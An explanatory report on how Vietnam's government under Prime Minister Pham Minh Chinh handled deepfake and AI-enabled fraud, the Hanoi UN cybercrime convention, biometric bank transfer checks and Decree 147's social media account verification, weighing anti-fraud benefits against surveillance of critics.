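# Vietnam's response to deepfakes, AI-enabled fraud and online content under Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh, 2021–2026

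## What part did Pham Minh Chinh play, and what did he say about AI and online crime?

Pham Minh Chinh was prime minister of Vietnam from 5 April 2021 to 7 April 2026. His government ordered police, banks and telecom companies to act against online fraud. A growing share of it was AI-enabled fraud, in which criminals use AI to make deception cheaper or more convincing, for example by cloning a relative's voice. Such a clone is a type of deepfake, which is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The government also tightened its control of social media, mainly through Decree 147 of November 2024, which requires users to verify their accounts before posting and platforms to remove content when the authorities ask. Officials presented these measures as protection from fraud and falsehood, while human rights groups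 saw them as tools for finding and silencing critics.

Chinh's personal role in this is harder to establish than his title suggests, because a Vietnamese prime minister runs the government but leads neither the state nor the ruling party.

### Who decides what in Vietnam

The Communist Party is Vietnam's only legal party. Its Politburo and Central Committee set the main lines of policy and choose who will hold the top state posts, and its general secretary outranks everyone else, including the prime minister. The 500-seat National Assembly passes the laws and elects the prime minister, in votes that are rarely close. Chinh won 96.25% of the vote in 2021. Until then he had run the party's Central Organisation Commission, which handles senior appointments, and a decade earlier he had been a deputy minister of public security.

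Chinh did not seek another term on the party's Central Committee in January 2026, so he could not remain prime minister. On 7 April the Assembly unanimously elected Le Minh Hung to replace him. Ha Le (2026) described Hung's career in *Mr. Le Minh Hung unanimously elected as new Prime Minister of Vietnam*. Hung had been governor of the State Bank from 2016 to 2020 and had led the Organisation Commission, which Chinh once headed, since 2024.

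The National Assembly passes laws. The government issues decrees, which are binding regulations that usually give effect to a law. The prime minister's office sends ministries and provinces official dispatches (*công điện*), which are urgent written orders that assign tasks but cannot create new offences. These distinctions are a rough guide to Chinh's responsibility. The dispatches on online fraud come closest to being his personal acts. A ministry drafted Decree 147, and the government he led issued it collectively. The decree relies on a cybersecurity law that dates from 2018, before he took office.

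The most important ministry was the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, including A05, the department for cybersecurity and high-tech crime. The ministry formally answered to Chinh. But To Lam, its minister from 2016 to May 2024, became state president and then, in August 2024, general secretary, which made him Chinh's superior in the party for the last twenty months of Chinh's term. For that reason, not every police campaign of the period should be attributed to Chinh.

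The State Bank of Vietnam is the central bank, with the rank of a ministry, and it writes the rules commercial banks follow when they move customers' money. The Ministry of Information and Communications supervised telecoms, the press and online platforms, and it drafted Decree 147. In February 2025, soon after the decree, the Assembly dissolved the ministry in a restructuring that took effect on 1 March. Most of its work, and its minister, went to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism took over the press and online content, and the Ministry of Public Security took over network information security, which gave the police a larger share of this work. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *A Closer Look at Vietnam's Decree 147 on Internet Services* (2025), warned companies that the decree's references to the old ministry could change.

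### The law already in force

Article 8 of the 2018 Law on Cybersecurity lists prohibited acts online, and descriptions of it differ widely. Tilleke & Gibbins give cyberterrorism, spreading malware and trading in banned goods as examples. Human Rights Watch, the New York-based campaign group, describes the article as a broad ban on any online criticism of the government or opposition to it. Each description covers only part of the list. Article 8 prohibits hacking and malware, which most countries outlaw, but also propaganda against the state, the distortion of history, and false information that causes public confusion. Police and ministries can interpret those last three categories very broadly. The law remained in force throughout Chinh's term. The Assembly passed a new Cybersecurity Law to replace it in December 2025, but this took effect only on 1 July 2026, after Chinh had left office.

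Prison sentences come from the Penal Code, and three of its articles recur in this story:

| Article | Offence | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | Making, storing or spreading propaganda against the state | 5 to 12 years; up to 20 in serious cases |
| 331 | Abusing democratic freedoms to infringe on the interests of the state | Up to 3 years; 2 to 7 if the act harms social order or security |
| 174 | Obtaining property by fraud | Rises with the sum taken; up to life from 500 million dong (about US$19,000) |

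Prosecutors regularly use Articles 117 and 331. In 2024, Vietnamese courts sentenced at least 36 people to long prison terms under one or the other for posts or livestreams that criticised the government, according to Human Rights Watch.

None of these provisions mentions AI. According to *Regulating deepfake*, an article in Vietnam Law Magazine, Vietnam had not yet passed a specialised law on deepfakes, and its existing rules dealt only indirectly with their consequences. This gap matters less for fraud. A swindler who clones a voice to obtain a bank transfer commits the same Article 174 offence as one who lies over the phone in his own voice, and the difficulty is catching him. A deepfake of a minister that causes no financial loss is a harder case. The closest provisions are Article 8's ban on false information and Article 331, so the authorities would handle a fabricated video under the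 same rules they apply to a critic's sincere opinion.

### What Chinh said about AI

Chinh often talked about AI, nearly always as an economic opportunity. At the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China, in June 2024, he described AI as a driver of growth and a field in which to train people, and did not mention online fraud, according to the transcript, *Address by Viet Nam Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh*. At a conference on AI and semiconductors in 2025, he announced plans to train 100,000 engineers. UNDP, the UN's development agency, reported in *Realizing AI's True Potential* (2025) that he also promised to protect people's safety and reduce technological risks, but he gave no further details.

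Chinh's fullest remarks on controlling AI date from 28 May 2025, when he shared a panel with Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, at the ASEAN-GCC Economic Forum in Kuala Lumpur. (ASEAN is the association of Southeast Asian states; the GCC is the Gulf Cooperation Council.) The forum was separate from the ASEAN–GCC–China summit held in the same city a day earlier. At the summit, he proposed a network linking the regions' financial centres, according to VietnamPlus's *Vietnam committed to stronger ASEAN*.

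On the panel, Chinh worried mainly about work. *Malaysia's prime minister thinks AI may need to operate independently* (Gordon, 2025) quotes him as saying, "People invent AI, not the other way around." He added that Vietnam would not allow AI to replace humans entirely or to take away their jobs and creativity. The government's news service put more emphasis on regulation. In *Prime Minister joins high-level discussion on artificial intelligence in Kuala Lumpur* (VGP, 2025), Chinh calls for AI that is safe, transparent and controlled, and for institutions that encourage its development while limiting its harmful effects. State radio's *Vietnam wants further AI cooperation, PM says* (VOV World) reports that he asked for control "in a safe, civilized and humane manner". But he also told the audience that there was no need to be afraid of AI and that Vietnam should promote it more and more,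 according to the longer account in *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh* (Thanh Hà).

Chinh wanted AI both promoted and controlled, but he did not say which uses he would restrict. A limited search in English and Vietnamese found no speech or interview in which he mentioned deepfakes or AI-made falsehoods, though he may have done so. On present evidence, the government's concern with deepfakes has to be traced through its orders and regulations rather than his speeches.

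### The Hanoi speech

In October 2025, Vietnam hosted the signing of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Vietnamese officials call the Hanoi Convention. State President Luong Cuong presided with UN Secretary-General António Guterres, and the minister of public security, Luong Tam Quang, signed for Vietnam, as the ministry reported in *UN Convention against Cybercrime Signing Ceremony officially opens in Hanoi*. Chinh was not the main host or signatory.

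Chinh gave the keynote at a high-level session that afternoon, 25 October. No country was strong enough to fight cybercrime alone, he argued, according to Ha Van (2025), in *Prime Minister calls on '5 countries to step up' implementation*. He then put forward five tasks, which the police ministry's English report, *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh calls on countries to take "Five Strengthenings"* (2025), lists under that name. He asked countries to strengthen:

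- international cooperation, including with the big technology companies
- national laws, in line with the convention
- investment in cybersecurity infrastructure
- the training of specialists who can investigate cybercrime
- participation in international legal frameworks for cyberspace

He also promised that Vietnam would fully meet its obligations, as Việt Nam News reported in *PM calls for efforts to turn Hanoi Convention into inspiration* (2025). At a press conference with Guterres, he presented the signing as evidence of the world's confidence in Vietnam, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Signing of Hanoi Convention shows global trust in Vietnam* (2025). The ministry's short report of the keynote does not mention AI. Of the five tasks, bringing national law into line with the convention matters most within Vietnam.

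### The UN convention and the quarrel over it

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on cybercrime on 24 December 2024. UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, calls it the first comprehensive global treaty on the subject. As Propp (2026) recalls in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Russia originally pushed for the convention, and its role explains some of the suspicion that has followed the treaty.

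The treaty, which the Council of the European Union published as *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), obliges member states to adopt a common set of offences, including hacking, illegal interception, damage to data and systems, computer forgery, online fraud and child sexual abuse material. Article 13, which applies to scams, covers anyone who dishonestly causes another person to lose property through "any deception as to factual circumstances" made by way of a computer system. Using a cloned voice to trick someone into sending money fits this description, although the article does not mention AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) write in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the convention is technologically neutral, and that using AI does not in itself turn an act into a new category of crime.

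The convention covers other deepfakes less clearly. Article 16 makes it an offence to share intimate images without consent, but it defines such an image as a visual recording that was private when it was made. A fabricated nude does not record a private moment, so it is doubtful that the article covers it, though the words "made by any means" could be read to include it. The convention also contains no offence of spreading falsehoods. Anjum and Abdalla report that China has proposed a supplementary protocol that would criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI, while the EU and its member states want any additional offence to be narrow and specific to cyberspace.

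The dispute over the treaty is about its rules on electronic evidence, and hardly anyone objects to its article on fraud. Besides the offences listed in the treaty, member states must help one another gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The treaty doesn't list these crimes, so which ones qualify depends on each country's penal code.

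Human Rights Watch's *UN Treaty Signing Highlights Vietnam's Curb on Online Dissent* (2025) applies that definition to Vietnam, the host of the signing. Article 331 carries a sentence of up to seven years, so criticism of the party can count as a serious crime. The group cites Truong Huy San, a prominent journalist who writes as Huy Duc. In June 2024 he posted about the growing political power of the police. Police arrested him days later, and a court sentenced him to 30 months under Article 331. Human Rights Watch concedes that Vietnam needed no treaty to convict him, but it fears that in later cases police could ask a foreign government for the payment records or IP address behind a post. It counted at least 35 more convictions of dissidents and activists over online posts in the first nine months of 2025.

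Going by the text, this objection holds. Only the aggravated form of Article 331 passes the four-year mark, but Article 117 passes it easily, as does any sizeable fraud under Article 174. The clause that would help Vietnamese police get the chat logs of a scam gang abroad would therefore also help them identify an anonymous critic.

The government defends the convention against cybercrime mainly as a way to fight scam gangs. President Luong Cuong told the ceremony that cybercrime "endangers security, undermines political and economic stability, and disrupts social life", according to the text released by Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A day earlier, Human Rights Watch had quoted the same phrase as welcoming a tool against any threat of that kind, but at the ceremony, at least, the president was talking about cybercrime. The government's practical argument is stronger than its rhetoric.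 Money from online fraud crosses borders faster than requests between police forces, and the treaty sets up a 24-hour contact network for tracing funds and identifying suspects, a benefit that the United Nations' *VIET NAM / GUTERRES CONVENTION AGAINST CYBERCRIME* (2025) reports from the Hanoi events. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security also maintains that the convention safeguards the fundamental principles of human rights. It can cite Article 6, under which nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of free expression, conscience or peaceful assembly.

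How well Article 6 protects against abusive requests depends on which country receives them. In the *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), published by Human Rights Watch, nineteen organisations call the safeguards weak and note that the treaty has no mechanism for suspending a state that systematically abuses rights. They also urge governments to use their right under the treaty to refuse requests, and to help only where the conduct is a crime in both countries. A democracy could therefore refuse a Vietnamese request about a Facebook post. But a government that had similar laws to Vietnam's and did not want to offend Hanoi could lawfully agree, leaving a Vietnamese exile there with little protection.

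To Lam signed Vietnam's decision to ratify the convention, dated 7 April 2026, the day Chinh left office, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*. Vietnam formally deposited its ratification ten days later, with conditions, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry on the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Vietnam will apply the convention only through its own constitution and laws. It also rejects the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, so no government could use that route to hold it to Article 6. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and was not yet in force by 4 December 2026, when 96 countries had signed and three had ratified, Propp reports.

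## How did the government fight deepfake scams and other AI-enabled fraud, and did it work?

On 28 March 2025 a woman in Hanoi's Long Bien district, whom the police call Mrs T., noticed a missed call from her daughter's account on the messaging app Viber and called back by video. Her daughter's picture appeared briefly before the call dropped. A message then blamed a poor signal and asked for money to exchange foreign currency at a good rate. Mrs T. sent more than 1.3 billion dong (about US$52,000) without checking. She became suspicious only when all the messages from the account vanished, and she went to the police, Tien Dung reported for the news site VietNamNet. According to An Vy's *Deepfake technology scams increase during Tet*, the daughter was studying abroad, which made the story about currency easier to believe.

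The Hanoi police used the case to warn people about deepfakes, but AI may not have produced the picture. A few seconds of ordinary video copied from social media would have looked much the same on a bad connection. Besides the picture, the fraudster needed an account in the daughter's name, an excuse for ending the call and somewhere to receive the money. The government aimed most of its measures at the bank accounts and phone numbers behind such frauds, and relied mainly on public warnings to deal with the fakes themselves.

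### Warnings to the public

The warnings go back at least to the spring of 2023. Calls with faked faces and voices rose sharply from the start of that year, according to Chongluadao, a Vietnamese anti-scam project. The Star's *Deepfake scams exposed* (9 May 2023) describes a Hanoi man who received an urgent request for a loan from his best friend's account on Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging app. At a conference in May 2024, Luong Tam Quang, then deputy minister of public security, described criminals who used deepfakes to pose as relatives or officials, according to an account published by the State Bank (Ngân hàng Nhà nước Việt Nam).

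After Mrs T.'s loss, the Hanoi police advised people to call the relative's usual number or meet in person, and to check that the name on the receiving account was correct. They also listed signs of a fake: a blank expression, lips out of sync with the sound, odd eye movements, and a caller who hangs up quickly and blames the signal. Days later, a senior Hanoi detective said that fraudsters had moved from simple impersonation to more advanced techniques, according to The Star's *Vietnamese authorities warn of rising AI-driven deepfake extortion scams* (2025).

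By January 2026 the advice had changed. The National Cybersecurity Association, which works under the patronage of the Ministry of Public Security, held a "Safe Tet" event with TikTok Vietnam on 29 January, shortly before the lunar new year. The Association's first warning was that images, voices and videos no longer prove who someone is, according to the ministry's *Joining hands to combat online scams* (2026). It also told people to stop and check when a caller hurries them, to share fewer pictures and recordings of themselves, and to pay only through official channels.

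This advice is better than a list of visual flaws because calling the daughter's usual number works however good the fake is. The flaws disappear as the software improves, and Mrs T. saw the fake too briefly to look for any.

Warnings can stop this kind of fraud. VietNamNet reported that another woman in Long Bien suspected a scam and refused when her "son" video-called to ask for more than 100 million dong for a study-abroad fee. It is much harder to establish whether the campaigns make such refusals more common. Google (2025) counted nearly 200 videos and over 13 million views in a little more than a month of a joint campaign with the police cybersecurity department, but view counts don't show whether viewers became less likely to send scammers money.

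### The prime minister's orders

Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Hoa Binh signed Dispatch 139 on Chinh's behalf on 23 December 2024. Its text, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Về việc tăng cường phòng ngừa, xử lý hoạt động lừa đảo* (2024), opens with an unusually frank diagnosis. Some ministries and provinces had lacked resolve, publicity had not kept up with new tricks, the rules on banking and telecoms had gaps, and some citizens were greedy or careless with their data. Binh then assigned tasks to more than a dozen bodies. Those that bear most directly on a case like Mrs T.'s went to three of them:

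- The Ministry of Public Security was to build a database of suspect bank accounts and e-wallets by the end of March 2025.
- The State Bank was to plan wider biometric authentication, for instance when a customer opens an account, changes the phone number that receives one-time codes or withdraws cash at the counter.
- The Ministry of Information and Communications was to make telecom companies deal with falsely registered SIM cards and look for ways to block suspicious calls, especially from abroad. It was also to work out with the State Bank how to match the owner of each account with the owner of the phone number attached to it.

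The dispatch mentions AI once, in an instruction to the Ministry of Science and Technology to develop tools for detecting and preventing online fraud, and does not mention deepfakes. It builds on a fraud directive of May 2020, so the campaign began before Chinh's government.

Chinh signed Dispatch 29 on 3 April 2025, six days after Mrs T.'s transfer, though nothing suggests that her case prompted it. He issued it to keep the crackdown on online fraud going during a reorganisation that abolished the district police, according to Phạm's *Peak of high-tech crime suppression when district police are not organized*. He told the army to watch the border and collect intelligence online. The Ministry of Finance was to identify companies that existed only on paper, according to VietnamPlus' *PM orders ramping up online fraud crackdown*, which, like Phạm's article, does not mention AI.

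Several of the banking tasks repeated tasks from Dispatch 139, whose deadline had passed three days earlier. Chinh again asked for face checks on the people who operate company accounts, a way to flag accounts used from foreign internet addresses, and the matching of accounts with SIM cards. He most likely repeated these requests because the work was unfinished. He also told banks to connect their systems with the police, receive lists of suspect accounts and warn customers when they transfer money.

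On 17 May 2025 he went further and called for a comprehensive campaign to review bank accounts and SIM cards, according to VietnamPlus' *PM requires comprehensive review of bank accounts, SIM cards*. Quang had already told the May 2024 conference that traders on Facebook and Telegram sold bank accounts from 200,000 dong (about US$8) each. Despite the review, a telecoms official acknowledged at the end of December 2025 that false SIM cards still existed, because people pass cards on without re-registering them or rent out their identity papers, according to Pham (2026), in *Vietnamese lose nearly $1.5B to online scams in last 5 years*.

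Blocking suspicious phone calls would not have helped Mrs T. unless the block also covered internet apps, because the caller contacted her through Viber. Accurate SIM records might have helped the police identify the caller afterwards, if the number was Vietnamese. The verification of social media accounts under Decree 147 rests on the same idea. Only the warning at the moment of transfer could have saved her money, and only if the receiving account was already on the list. A gang that uses a new account for each large theft would avoid the warning.

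### The face check on larger transfers

The most concrete measure came before both dispatches. In December 2023 the State Bank issued Decision 2345, in force since 1 July 2024, which requires biometric authentication for larger transfers: the bank checks the customer's face, or another bodily feature, against a stored record before the money moves. The thresholds stand in Ngân hàng Nhà nước Việt Nam's *Quyết định 2345/QĐ-NHNN năm 2023 triển khai giải pháp an toàn* (2023). Let *G* be the amount of a transfer and *S* the total that the account has already sent that day since the last face check. The bank must check the customer if

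*G* > 10 million dong, or *G* + *S* > 20 million dong.

These thresholds are about US$390 for a single transfer and US$780 for the running total. The running total returns to zero after each check, so a customer who has just passed a check can make a small transfer without another one. The bank compares the customer's face with the data on the chip of their identity card, with the state's electronic identity system, or with its own copy of the data, verified against one of those two sources. For a single transfer above 500 million dong, or once the day's total passes 1.5 billion, the customer must also confirm by a stronger method, such as a code generated for that one transaction. The bank must also check customers before they first use its app or when they use it on a new phone.

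Pham Tien Dung, the deputy governor who signed the decision, defended the 10-million threshold to VietNamNet. He said that only 11% of transactions exceeded it and that nobody should have to show their face to buy a bottle of water.

The new-phone rule best illustrates the measure's purpose. If a thief obtains a customer's password through a fake bank website and installs the banking app on his own phone, the theft fails unless he can also fool the app's check of the customer's face.

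Mrs T. would have passed the face check, because both the account and the face were hers. If she sent the whole sum from her phone in one transfer, the bank would also have required the extra confirmation, and she would presumably have given it. The State Bank knew about this gap. At the May 2024 conference, Dung named three common frauds against account holders. Criminals took over a victim's phone, moved the victim's details to another device, or manipulated the victim into sending the money voluntarily. A face check does little to stop the third kind, which includes the deepfake call.

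The rule can still help such victims indirectly, because a gang that moves the money through a rented account needs the account holder's face for every large transfer. But criminals soon adapted. They paid students to open accounts and then collected their phones, passwords and even face data, the State Bank warned in a document that VietNamNet described. Others used the rule as a pretext, posing as bank staff who needed to update customers' biometric records, according to a deputy director of the Ho Chi Minh City police cited in Công Thương, the trade ministry's newspaper.

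The State Bank's first results nevertheless showed a sharp drop in reported fraud cases. Banks reported about 700 cases of customers losing money to fraud in August 2024, roughly half the monthly average for January to July. The number of accounts that received such money fell by 72%, to 678. *Giảm 50% số vụ việc khách hàng bị lừa đảo mất tiền*, published by Vietnam's deposit insurer (DIV), gives these figures and includes a police colonel's view that the rule had made it harder for criminals to move money through personal accounts. The number of receiving accounts fell more steeply than the number of cases, as one would expect if the rule mainly hurt people who rent accounts.

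This evidence covers only one month and relies on figures that the banks reported about themselves. A better test was possible because Decision 2345 gave banks under "special control", meaning troubled banks that the State Bank supervises closely, until January 2025 to comply. If fraud had fallen at the other banks in late 2024 and stayed level at the troubled banks, the case for the rule would be much stronger. The published results do not include this comparison.

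From January 2025 the State Bank also barred personal customers from online payments and withdrawals until their bank had matched their identity papers and biometric data. It extended the rule to company accounts in July.

### Tracing the money

After Mrs T. pressed the button, recovering her money depended on tracing it quickly. Stolen money passes through several accounts within minutes, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam studies pilot system to trace cash flows in fraud cases* (2026). Quang admitted in 2024 that tracing such money with the banks took a long time and recovered little.

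Dispatch 139 had called for a joint procedure to deal with such cases quickly. The police and the State Bank signed a formal agreement on 23 June 2026, eleven weeks after Chinh left office. They promised to share information, to freeze accounts and trace money more efficiently, and to tighten control over how accounts are opened, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *MPS, SBV sign coordination regulation on cyber fraud prevention and control* (2026). The head of the police cybersecurity department leads the working group.

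The tracing system was still at the pilot stage in November 2026, according to *Bộ Công an phối hợp Ngân hàng Nhà nước thí điểm* (2026) in the city's police newspaper, Báo Công Thành Phố Hồ Chí Minh. The warning system was further along. Nearly 100 financial institutions had connected to it, and the State Bank had flagged more than 668,000 accounts, Viet Nam News reported. Banks had sent millions of warnings and recovered or temporarily held transfers worth trillions of dong. This is real progress on Chinh's orders in Dispatch 29. But the total combines money returned to victims with money that banks only delayed, and the figures do not show how many of the flagged customers were innocent.

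Face checks, SIM reviews and lists of suspect accounts do not apply to some frauds that bypass banks. In January 2026 a Hanoi family told VietNamNet that criminals had hacked the phone of a woman of nearly 80, studied her messages and then called her with an AI-generated video of her grandson, a student in the United States. The fake grandson said he needed a computer and that the discount would soon end. The woman had no bank account, so the gang came to her home and collected cash.

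### What the numbers measure

Survey and police figures for 2025 show opposite trends. The Association's survey found that 0.18% of users had fallen victim to a scam in 2025, down from 0.45% in 2024, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam intensifies fight against deepfake-powered online scams*. The police cybersecurity department recorded more than 1,500 online scams from January to August 2025, up 65% on a year earlier, with losses above 1.6 trillion dong (about US$61 million), Công Thương reported.

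The survey and the police figures can both be right. A survey can pick up small losses that victims may never report, such as two million dong paid to a fake online shop. The police count only the cases that reach them, and those are large, averaging about 1.1 billion dong each in 2025, close to what Mrs T. lost. The survey's rate of 0.18% also means far more victims, 18,000 for every ten million people, while the police recorded some 1,500 cases in a country of about 100 million. The police count can also rise because more victims come forward, which is one aim of the campaigns.

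Neither VietnamPlus nor Khánh An's *Every 5 minutes there is a deepfake scam* reports how many people answered the survey or how the Association chose them. The sample size matters because the rates are so low. Among 1,000 respondents, a fall from 0.45% to 0.18% would mean a drop from four or five victims to about two, which could easily be chance.

The Association isn't neutral either. Quang chaired it while he was deputy police minister, and his deputies there included the head of the cybersecurity department and the State Bank's Dung. It makes an anti-fraud app, and its deputy secretary-general credited the fall to awareness work by the authorities, technology companies, professional bodies and the press. This is a reason for caution, but it hardly proves the survey was slanted, since the police under Quang also published the less flattering count.

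The police figures do not form a consistent series. The latest, in VOV's *Lừa đảo trực tuyến giảm 20% trong 9 tháng* (2026), show a 20% fall in online scams in the first nine months of 2026, which Bạch Dương's *Tỷ lệ tội phạm lừa đảo trực tuyến tại Việt Nam giảm* (2026) attributes to the cybersecurity department.

| Period | Online fraud cases | Losses in dong | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 3,500 | over 2.4 trillion | Ngân hàng Nhà nước Việt Nam |
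| January–August 2025 | over 1,500 | over 1.6 trillion | Công Thương |
| 2020 to end of 2025 | over 24,000 | nearly 40 trillion | Pham |
| January–June 2026 | nearly 1,000 | "trillions" | Viet Nam News |
| January–September 2026 | over 1,800 | no figure | VOV |

The 20% fall to 1,800 cases is hard to reconcile with earlier police figures. It implies about 2,250 cases in the first nine months of 2025, but the police had counted only about 1,500 by the end of August. September would have had to add about 750, four times the monthly average until then. More likely, the department revised its 2025 figures or changed what it counts. The total since 2020 comes from a different department, the criminal police, and averages about 4,000 cases a year.

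The banks' numbers also conflict with those of the police. Banks reported 700 cases in August 2024 alone, whereas the 65% rise implies that the police recorded only about 900 in the first eight months of that year. For 2023, Quang also cited an official warning portal's figure of 390 trillion dong in losses, more than 150 times the police figure. That would average almost US$1 million for each of the portal's nearly 16,000 reports, so it can hardly be the sum of what victims reported.

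It is hard to tell whether Chinh's orders contributed to the fall in the survey or the rise in police cases, because too much else changed at the same time, including the criminals' methods and the public's willingness to report. The fall in 2026 is even weaker evidence of his effect, as he was in office for only the first three months of that year.

None of these counts separates fraud that used AI from fraud that did not. A speaker at "Safe Tet" instead gave a global estimate of US$200 million lost to deepfake fraud in the first quarter of 2025. According to Pham, the criminal police list deepfake calls as one of nine main schemes and say that posing as the authorities is the most common. The largest sums may well be lost to other kinds of fraud. On 28 March 2026, in one of his last acts on the subject, Chinh wrote to congratulate the police on breaking up ONUS, a cryptocurrency scheme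 whose operators had taken tens of trillions of dong. In the letter, which appears in the Ministry of Public Security's *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh commends security forces for outstanding achievements* (2026), he asked for more public warnings and did not mention AI.

Deepfake calls still continued after Chinh's government left office. Đại Đoàn Kết's *Cảnh giác trước 25 kịch bản lừa đảo trên không gian mạng* (2026), published in September, warned that criminals were using faked faces and voices. In late November, a report from Da Nang, VnExpress' *5 thủ đoạn nổi cộm của tội phạm mạng trong năm 2026* (2026), named the use of a relative's cloned voice to ask for a loan as one of the year's prominent scams.

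## What does account verification under Decree 147 do about fraud, and about anonymous speech?

Decree 147 covers the online accounts that fraudsters use to contact victims, while the bank rules target the accounts that receive the money. Social media platforms must link an account to a Vietnamese phone number or a personal identification number before its user may post. The same rule applies to people who criticise the government under a pen name, and most of the dispute over the decree is about them.

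### Where the decree came from

Decree 147 replaced Decree 72 of 2013, which governed internet services and online information, and the 2018 decree that amended it. It runs to 223 pages and also regulates domain names, video games and internet cafés. *An analysis of Decree 147 on social media*, written by Altman-Lupu and Swanton (2025) for the human rights group Project88, traces the decree's drafting. The government approved the plan for a new decree on 31 December 2020, and the Ministry of Information and Communications began work on 23 March 2021, two weeks before Chinh became prime minister. Deputy Prime Minister Ho Duc Phoc signed the final text on Chinh's behalf.

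Altman-Lupu and Swanton write that officials drafted the decree behind closed doors, but they say in their notes that 106 agencies and companies, including eight foreign organisations, commented on it. The ministry evidently consulted business, though perhaps not the people who would have to verify their accounts.

### What the rules require

Article 23 of the Government of Vietnam's *Management, Provision, and Use of Internet Services and Cyber Information* (2024, English text) sets the rules for cross-border platforms. Its main duties apply to any foreign service that leases data storage in Vietnam or averages at least 100,000 visits a month from the country over six consecutive months. Facebook and YouTube are far above that threshold, with about 65 million and 35 million Vietnamese accounts respectively, according to official statistics from 2020.

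These platforms must apply the following rules:

- Users verify their accounts with a Vietnamese phone number. The platform may accept a personal identification number instead only if the user confirms that they have no such phone number.
- Anyone who livestreams for commercial purposes must verify with an identification number.
- Parents or guardians register accounts for children under 16 with their own details, and supervise what the children read and post.
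- Only verified accounts may post, comment, livestream or share.
- The platform stores each user's full name, date of birth and phone or identification number, and gives them to the authorities on written request.

Platforms had 90 days from 25 December 2024, or until about 25 March 2025, to verify existing accounts. The ministries can fine a company that fails to comply and block its service. Domestic networks must verify their users too.

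The decree does not require people to post under their real names. The phone number stays with the platform, so someone who receives a message from a verified account still can't tell who wrote it. Public bodies, companies and influencers may ask for a visible mark of verification, which helps readers spot impostors, but friends and relatives who are ordinary users have no such mark.

Article 23 requires the platform to verify the number, but not the name and birth date that a user enters. In most cases, then, the link between an account and a real person is only as reliable as the phone company's record of who registered the SIM card.

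### What verification does about fraud

Altman-Lupu and Swanton report that the ministry argued in its drafting papers that verification would help the authorities detect and deal with violations, and would stop people from using anonymous accounts for "fraudulent acts". Experts cited in The Saigon Times' *Vietnam mandates ID verification for social media users* said it would also make misinformation harder to spread, because investigators could trace the source.

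The party leadership has taken the same position in Directive 57, issued by the Secretariat of the party's Central Committee. The directive calls for a national digital identity system that covers social media users. It also orders a crackdown on unregistered SIM cards and anonymous or fake accounts, the newspaper reports. Party directives of this kind bind the government, so the policy does not depend on who is prime minister.

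A professional gang can get around the rule in several ways. It can hijack the relative's real account, which may already be verified, and the platform's records will then lead the police to the relative. It can open a new account with a SIM card registered to a stranger, since these cards were still circulating at the end of 2025 despite the government's review. A gang working from abroad can probably register with a foreign number, because a platform can hardly require a Vietnamese number from every user worldwide.

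The ban on unverified accounts lists articles, comments and livestreams but does not mention private messages or video calls, although the phrase "share information" might cover them. The swindler who called Mrs T. used those means three days after the deadline for verifying existing accounts.

Verification probably helps more in investigating fraud than in preventing it, and more against amateurs than against gangs. Even a SIM card registered in a false name has a seller and a registration date that investigators can check, and the same number may lead them to other accounts. Police can also question whoever rented out their identity papers. If banks match account holders with phone numbers, as the prime minister's office ordered in Dispatch 139, a number from Facebook could lead to a bank account. People who cheat others from their own phones now run a greater risk of being caught, which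 may deter some of them.

The stricter rule for commercial livestreams suits a different kind of fraud, in which a seller takes the money and sends a fake or nothing at all, because the seller can be found through an official identity number, whatever name the shop uses. The authorities have since gone further by requiring people who trade on social media to link their trading accounts to the national electronic identity from July 2027, according to VietNamNet's *Từ tháng 7/2027, tài khoản mạng xã hội phải được xác thực*. VietNamNet's *Vietnam targets full identity verification for online sellers from 2027* reports that a scheme for 2027 to 2030 aims to verify every online seller, livestream seller and affiliate marketer.

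These rules for sellers weaken the fraud argument for verifying everybody else. If identity matters most where money changes hands, the government could have required verification only from sellers and exempted people who only comment. A sellers-only rule would miss impostors, who do not register as sellers, but professional impostors are also the people best able to get around the general rule.

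### What it does to an anonymous critic

Suppose a clerk criticises her local officials on Facebook under a pen name, using an account verified with her own phone number. If Facebook complies with an official's written request, it hands over the number. Article 79 of the decree then obliges the phone company to supply the subscriber data that identifies her. Neither step requires a judge's approval. The request must serve "the state management, investigation, and handling of violations" of the internet rules, and those rules rely on Article 8 of the 2018 Law on Cybersecurity, which bans propaganda against the state.

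Human Rights Watch objects that Decree 147 exposes dissidents, who have tended to post anonymously, to arrest. It cites international standards under which an independent authority should decide, case by case, whether a request for user data is necessary and proportionate, and the user should be able to challenge it. Article 23 provides for none of this. Agencies must make requests in writing and for one of the listed purposes, so Altman-Lupu and Swanton overstate slightly when they write that nothing in the decree limits the agencies' access. But one of those purposes, "state management", is so broad that it would exclude very little.

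They also write, incorrectly, that the decree requires platforms to store user data inside Vietnam. Article 23 requires platforms to keep the data but does not specify where. The duty to store it in the country comes from the 2018 Cybersecurity Law.

Article 21 of the decree forbids online services from disclosing a user's information unless the user agrees or a competent authority asks for it. This protects the clerk from advertisers and data thieves, but not from the officials she has criticised.

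The broader defence of the decree is that freedom of speech has lawful limits. Vietnam's constitution guarantees free speech and leaves it to the law to regulate how people exercise it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Vietnam ratified in 1982, also permits restrictions to protect national security or public order, but they must be necessary as well as lawful. This weakens the fraud argument, because catching swindlers does not require letting officials identify a critic without outside review. A court could approve requests in fraud cases and refuse the others.

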